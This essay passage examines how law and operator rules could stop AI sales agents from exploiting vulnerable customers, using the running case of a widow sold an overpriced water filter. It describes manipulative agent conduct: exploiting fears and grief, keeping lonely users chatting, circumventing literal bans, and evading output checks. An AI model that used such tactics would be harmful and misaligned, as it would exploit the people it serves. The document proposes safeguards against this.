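An AI agent can exploit someone without selling her anything. Suppose a political campaign's agent uses the widow's fear of burglars to persuade her to give $50 to a candidate. California's elder abuse law could apply because she has parted with property. If the agent uses the same fear to win her vote, none of the American laws applied to her filter would cover it, because she has made no contract, transferred no property and bought no financial product. The agent's messages are also political speech, which the First Amendment would protect far more strongly than a sales pitch.

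The law is less settled when an agent obtains personal information rather than money. A companion app might use a lonely man's trust to learn about his debts and his health without charging him. Privacy law may limit what the company does with these facts, but consumer protection law often applies only if there was some kind of trade. In 2023 an Indiana judge dismissed the state's suit against TikTok, ruling that downloading a free app was not a consumer transaction (Insurance Journal, 2024). An appeal court revived the suit the following year, reasoning that users gave their personal data in exchange. Florida makes the same argument about ChatGPT, alleging that users give "valuable consumer data" as well as money in exchange for the service.

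These laws are harder to apply when people lose attention rather than money. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, companion apps kept people talking after they had said goodbye, but nobody lost any money. Montana's privacy law restricts design features that significantly extend a minor's use of a service without consent. That rule doesn't protect adults, even lonely ones. The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities can apply without a purchase, but only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

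Even a sympathetic court would have trouble remedying losses other than money. It can cancel the widow's loan and order the retailer to refund her payments, but it can't undo a vote, make a disclosed secret private again or return a year of evenings spent talking to an agent. If a law applied and an attorney general chose to sue, the court could order the company to change the agent or pay a penalty.

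## Writing the legal standards into an agent's rules

When a court orders a retailer to change its agent, someone has to write down what the agent should do instead. The rule "Don't exploit anyone" is too vague, because judges who have heard all the evidence still disagree about what counts as exploitation.

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a ban on sales calls after 9 p.m., settles in advance what a seller may do. Under a standard, such as a ban on calls at unreasonable hours, a judge decides afterwards whether a particular call was allowed. A seller can easily check that it complies with a rule, but it can also plan around one, as CashCall did when it chose a loan size just outside California's interest cap. A standard is harder to evade, but it gives sellers less warning, and the customer has usually lost her money by the time a judge applies it.

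### Which of them an AI agent can follow

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out in *Law-Following AI* that legal scholars tended to imagine translating a few laws into computer code, since older software could follow only rules. They think this view is out of date, because AI models can now read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They expect future agents to find the relevant law, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in hard cases.

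"Law-Following AI" proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents directly and require designers to build agents that refuse illegal actions, even when the person or company they serve wants those actions taken. It focuses mainly on high-stakes settings such as government, where officials' immunity makes it hard to sue anyone afterwards. The argument also applies to some extent to sales, because few customers will sue over $30.

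But the proposal concentrates on areas such as core criminal law, which is usually more definite than the law on exploitation. In *Kobelt*, Australian judges disagreed about whether a storekeeper's conduct was unconscionable. An agent that reads all their opinions will find good arguments for both answers, and one trained to sell may tend to favor the answer that allows the sale.

A model can also recognise a risk and still not act on it. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GRANDGUARD* with requests that could be dangerous for an older person, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. They listed 50 types of risk, partly from 1,000 posts in an online eldercare forum and 25 reports of AI-related harm, and gave ten models the same 500 requests.

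Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 95.2% of the requests as unsafe when asked, but only 45.0% of its answers to them were safe. Six other models also recognised more risks than they handled safely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 89.8% of the requests safely. The scoring was strict, because an answer had to mention the age-related risk as well as avoid the harm, and most of the unsafe answers failed only one of these requirements. The models also date from 2025. Still, a designer can't assume that a model that explains undue influence correctly will avoid it during a sale.

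Fan and colleagues added a second model that checked each request for risks and gave the first model private instructions before it answered. The share of GPT-5.1's answers that were safe rose from 56.2% to 91.7%, though one weaker model reached only 47.8%.

An operator can therefore use both rules and standards. Ordinary software can enforce numerical limits, such as a maximum price, so that nothing in the chat can change them. For everything else, the model can follow the standard, written in plain language, and a second model can check its replies.

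### Conduct to ban for every customer

Some instructions don't depend on knowing who is vulnerable. An operator could forbid its agent to do any of these things to anyone:

- use a hardship, fear or loss that the customer has mentioned as a reason to buy
- promise that buying will relieve a feeling
- use a deadline, even a real one, to hurry someone who wants to think
- discourage the customer from comparing prices or asking somebody else
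- claim expertise it lacks, or claim to be on the customer's side
- urge the purchase again after the customer has declined

The first ban is the most important and the hardest to word. If the widow writes that she is afraid of lead in her water, the agent has to be able to answer directly that "this filter removes lead", even though that is also the best sales pitch available. A workable version would let the agent answer a worry with facts about the product but forbid it to bring the worry up again.

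A model told never to mention a customer's anxiety could follow that rule literally and still write that "many of our buyers finally stopped worrying", and training the model to sell would reinforce that sentence if it worked. So the instructions should include the ban's purpose, which is to stop the agent from using customers' troubles to sell to them. The operator can then test the agent with pairs of messages that differ by one sentence, as Jiang and colleagues did. A program that checks each reply before the customer sees it would be a useful backup, although the detectors in their study missed many exploitative replies.

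These bans are a fairly small burden on an honest seller, and even a customer with excellent judgment loses nothing when a shop doesn't use her husband's death to sell her a filter.

### Limits on price and affordability

An agent can follow all those bans and still sell the widow a $6,000 filter, so the next step is to limit the deals it can offer. The figures in this table are invented, and no law requires the first two limits.

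| Limit | Applied to the widow |
|---|---|
| The price is at most 1.5 times the typical price of comparable products, unless a manager outside sales approves a written reason | $6,000, against a limit of $3,000 |
| The monthly loan payment is at most half of what the customer has left after fixed costs | $216, against a limit of $75 |
| The agent states the total cost of the loan before the customer applies | $12,985 |

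The first two limits would each stop the sale. But an operator could defeat the price limit by comparing its filter only with other expensive ones, or by adding a service plan that makes the product hard to compare. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales should choose the comparisons.

The payment limit depends on figures the customer supplies. An agent with a sales goal might hint that a slightly higher income would get the loan approved, so it should never reveal the threshold or suggest a number. The lender should check the income independently. Asking about income before selling a $20 phone case would be intrusive, so the check should apply only to credit. It therefore won't protect someone who empties her savings to pay in cash.

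### Signs that call for extra care

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, and its guidance is a good source of signs that a customer needs more care. The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm doesn't take appropriate care. It groups the causes under four headings:

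- health, including cognitive impairment
- life events, such as bereavement or losing a job
- resilience, meaning the ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock
- capability, such as literacy and confidence with money

This covers more people than the EU's ban on exploitative AI, including a recently widowed man of 45. The FCA also lists having little or no access to help, which applies to the widow.

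Under the guidance, staff should listen for signs of confusion, such as "I can't understand the letter you sent me" or requests to repeat something, and for mentions of medication. They should gently follow up a clear sign, but they aren't expected to look for vulnerability or to keep asking when a customer plainly doesn't want to say more. Most of the listed signs can appear in a chat, but shortness of breath, which is also on the list, can't.

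The guidance is more of a standard than a rule, because firms must treat customers fairly but don't have to take any of the specific steps it describes. In July 2026 the FCA added a note directing firms to the newer Consumer Duty for some of its latest expectations.

In February 2020, 46% of British adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability. Because this is so common, finding one such characteristic in a customer can justify having the agent explain more clearly, but it hardly justifies having the agent refuse to sell.

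### When four flags out of five are wrong

Even a much narrower category would be hard to detect accurately. Suppose 3% of a retailer's 100,000 customers have seriously impaired judgment, and the retailer's detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 2,400 customers, miss 600 and wrongly flag 9,700.

| | Seriously impaired | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
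| Flagged | 2,400 | 9,700 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 87,300 |

The detector flags 12,100 people, and 2,400 of those flags, about one in five, are correct. The detector sounds more accurate because 80% is much more than 10%, but the 10% applies to a group more than thirty times as large.

Even a better detector would raise many false alarms if risky requests were rare. The best one Fan and colleagues trained caught 96.3% of risky requests, and 96.1% of its alarms were right, but half of the requests in their test were risky. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the safe requests. With the same error rates, if only 3% of requests were risky, about 43% of its alarms would be right.

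If the retailer refused to sell to everyone its detector flagged, it would turn away about four people with adequate judgment for each impaired person. That might be justified if the only filter on offer cost three times the usual price, because an impaired buyer could lose thousands of dollars while the others would only miss a bad deal, but the price and affordability limits should already have blocked that sale. Most of the remaining sales would be of fairly priced filters that people can afford, and refusing those would often hurt impaired customers too, since they may just want clean water.

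Milder responses do much less harm when the detector is wrong. A plain summary of the cost takes a minute to read, and most people would find it useful. Protections that apply to every customer also cover the 600 impaired customers the detector missed.

Any stronger measure should wait for a second check. If an employee phoned all 12,100 flagged customers for ten minutes each, the calls would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year. If the employee were as accurate as the detector and made mistakes independently of it, 1,920 correct flags and 970 wrong ones would remain, so about two thirds would be right. But the two checks together would miss 1,080 of the 3,000 impaired customers, so the retailer would still need the general protections.

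### Responses that suit the sign

An agent can respond to what a customer says without deciding whether she is impaired.

| What the customer writes | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| She can't follow the paperwork, or she repeats a question | Gives the price, monthly payment and total cost in a few plain sentences, stops urging her to buy and offers a call with a person |
| She is frightened, ill or recently bereaved | Answers her questions and makes no offer unless she asks for one |
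| She has nobody to ask | Gives her the details of an independent advice service and leaves the offer open |
| She is short of money | Shows the cheapest suitable product first and doesn't suggest credit |
| She wants to stop or think | Ends the sale and sends no reminders |

The FCA recommends that automated processes for customers in financial difficulty include a way to reach a person. It also describes the TEXAS method for handling what customers disclose. Staff thank the customer, explain how the firm will use the information, ask for explicit consent or check whether she objects, ask a few questions to understand her situation, and tell her where to find help. An agent could follow these steps almost unchanged, but the firm would have to use the information as the agent said it would.

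Delaying the sale is a stronger response. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms, lets a firm stop a payment or trade under its rule *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes have an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The firm must also reasonably believe that someone has financially exploited the customer or is trying to.

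The firm has to start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must tell everyone authorised to use the account about the hold, except anyone it suspects or can't reach. The hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court. The rule permits these holds but doesn't require them.

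FINRA (2026) has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve longer holds, up to 145 business days instead of 55. It also wants a "speed bump", a delay of up to 10 business days for customers of any age when a firm reasonably suspects fraud. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02*, which proposed an earlier version, the delay gives the firm a chance to talk to the customer away from the fraudster's influence.

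A retailer can't copy this rule unchanged. A broker who stops a payment is usually protecting the customer from somebody else, but a retailer would have to suspect its own agent and delay its own revenue, so it has little incentive to form that "reasonable belief". Its delay should therefore start automatically, for example whenever a customer buys on credit after saying that she doesn't understand the documents.

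FINRA also requires brokers to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact when a customer opens an account. The firm can call this person if it suspects exploitation or failing health, but the contact has no power over the account. In a 2024 survey cited by FINRA, 42% of investors said they had named someone. Of those who hadn't, 81% didn't remember being asked, and about half were willing to name one. NASAA (2026), which represents state and provincial securities regulators, wants firms to explain in writing when they might call the contact, since some haven't done so.

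A retailer could ask customers to name a contact before any large sale on credit. This would help many older customers, but not a widow who has nobody to name. It could also seriously harm a customer whose contact is the relative pressing her to spend.

A cooling-off period lets a buyer change her mind after the sale. In the United States, a federal rule gives people three business days to cancel many purchases made at home from a visiting seller, but it excludes sales made entirely online. EU law gives online shoppers 14 days to return most goods. Under both, the customer has to act, and someone who couldn't understand the contract may not be able to cancel it either.

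An operator could reverse this by making the order lapse unless the customer confirms it the next day. The agent would send one neutral message with the price and total cost, and do nothing if she didn't reply. For something urgent, like a replacement fridge, the retailer could deliver at once and give her more time to return it free of charge.

### Paternalism and age discrimination

One objection is that these measures treat adults like children. An 81-year-old may know that a filter is overpriced and want it anyway.

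The objection barely applies to the bans on tactics, which restrict only what the seller does. It applies more strongly to delays, though a delay of one night is much easier to defend than one of 145 business days. FINRA accepts that some investors will feel holds impose on their autonomy, and that a delay can make them miss an opportunity. It couldn't estimate how large these effects would be. According to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*, the president of a trade group for securities firms objected to "months-long freezes, account holds, or intrusive data collection", although the group supported short delays.

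The limits on price and affordability are the most paternalistic, because they block a deal the customer says she wants. A customer whose son helps with her bills might be able to afford a payment that fails the affordability calculation. The retailer could let her ask a manager for an exception and show what other money she has. But the agent shouldn't suggest this, because exceptions would soon become a routine part of selling.

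Age discrimination is a separate problem. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids lenders from rejecting applicants because they are old. A lender can reject the widow because the payments exceed her spare income, but it would also have to reject a 30-year-old with the same finances.

Age is also a poor substitute for evidence of impairment. Suppose a fifth of a shop's customers over 80 had seriously impaired judgment. A rule that treated every customer over 80 as impaired would be wrong four times out of five, about as often as the detector's flags are. It would also insult people because of their age, which none of their answers could change.

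FINRA's rule uses age more carefully. Customers aged 65 or over are eligible for a hold, but the firm still needs a reason to suspect exploitation. Fan and colleagues likewise advise designers to treat age as one cue among several and to avoid patronising language, but under their own scoring an answer fails unless it explicitly mentions the age-related risk. The FCA gives better advice on this point. It advises firms to avoid calling customers vulnerable and to respond to what might harm them. The agent can tell the widow the total cost of a loan without mentioning that she is 81.

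The fairest solution may be to give every customer who borrows more than, say, $1,000 the plain summary and the overnight wait. Nobody would have to prove that she was confused or be singled out. But tens of thousands of people who weren't confused would also have to wait until morning for a water filter.

### Records for review

When a firm places a hold on a suspicious request, FINRA requires it to record the request, the reasons for the hold, the name and title of the person who authorised the hold, the notices sent, the internal review and the grounds for any extension. An operator could keep a similar file whenever its agent delays a sale or a manager approves an exception. The file should identify the version of the model and its instructions, so that an expert can re-run the conversation later. The operator can record what the customer wrote and how the agent responded without diagnosing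 the customer.

Someone has to read the records for a purpose other than increasing sales. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese matchmaking service whose AI agent sells subscriptions to the parents of single adults. The service reviews conversations for safety, quality and business results. The researchers compared quality scores with actual payments in 60 conversations held by human staff. They then proposed giving pacing, which was associated with more sales, 40% of the weight in the score, and giving no weight to remembering what the customer had said, which was not.

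That makes sense for predicting revenue, but a quality score that rewards whatever precedes a payment can't show whether the customer was treated well. An operator should keep its safety review separate and assign it to people without sales targets.

The FCA aims for vulnerable consumers to do as well as others, so the reviewers could compare customers who showed a sign of difficulty with those who didn't. They could look at the prices each group paid, how often they cancelled and how many missed a loan payment. If confused customers regularly paid more for the same filter, something would be wrong even if each transcript looked polite.

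### Help on the customer's side

All of this depends on the retailer, which profits from the sale. A customer could also use her own software. Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* describes AI agents that could visit every relevant website, compare final prices with all fees included and make the purchase. Such an agent would have found the $2,000 filters.

Van Loo argues that businesses have long used lawsuits and technical barriers to block such tools, and that Amazon is now blocking consumers who shop with ChatGPT and other AI agents. In the 1930s, American law strengthened unions and investment advisers, which help workers and investors, but did nothing comparable for consumers. Van Loo wants the law to remove the barriers and, in some cases, to require the consumer's agent to be loyal to her. Without that duty, a shopping agent could take a commission from the retailer and steer her to the same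 filter.

Other software only warns the user. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (*AI Watchdog*, 2026) built a browser tool that monitors a chat with an AI system and alerts the user to signs of manipulation. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI system that sometimes tried to steer them.

People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the tool and 53.7% with a short warning at the moment of manipulation. Explaining the tactics beforehand didn't clearly help, and neither did a warning that made people type a response. In every group, most people never reported any manipulation themselves, so the short warning seems to have changed what they did without making them better at spotting the tactics.

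This result is more encouraging than the one in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, where labels had no clear effect. But each group had only about 30 people, nobody was spending their savings, and more than half of the bad recommendations still succeeded. Someone like the widow would also need to know that the tool existed and get it working.

### The widow's sale under the rules

Suppose the retailer had adopted all of these measures. The widow opens the chat and writes that she is anxious about her water, can't follow paperwork and has nobody to ask. The agent tells her what the filters remove and that her water company publishes free test results, and it doesn't mention her anxiety again.

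The retailer told the agent to sell the $6,000 model, but that would break the price limit, so the agent offers one at $2,000. She asks about paying monthly. On the original loan terms, the payment would be about $72, just under her $75 limit. The agent tells her the price, the monthly payment and the total of about $4,330 in three short sentences. It also offers her a call with an employee and the number of a free advice service.

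The order then stays pending until the next day. If she confirms it, she will pay about $8,650 less than in the original sale. If she doesn't reply, the order doesn't go through.

She may still have bought something she didn't need. Her tap water might be safe, and no rule requires the agent to tell her so. She has also taken an expensive loan that uses nearly half of her spare money and passed the affordability check by about $3.

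A customer who hid her confusion, or typed too fluently for anyone to notice it, would get the rules' general protections but no extra care. An agent might also steer people in ways that no ban describes, such as describing the cheaper of two filters with slightly less enthusiasm. Reviewers would probably miss this in a single transcript but could find it by comparing many.

One retailer's rules also cannot stop small losses from adding up across many shops, and the EU's ban has the same weakness. The shops could share information about the widow, but they would then hold a common list of an isolated woman's purchases and weaknesses.
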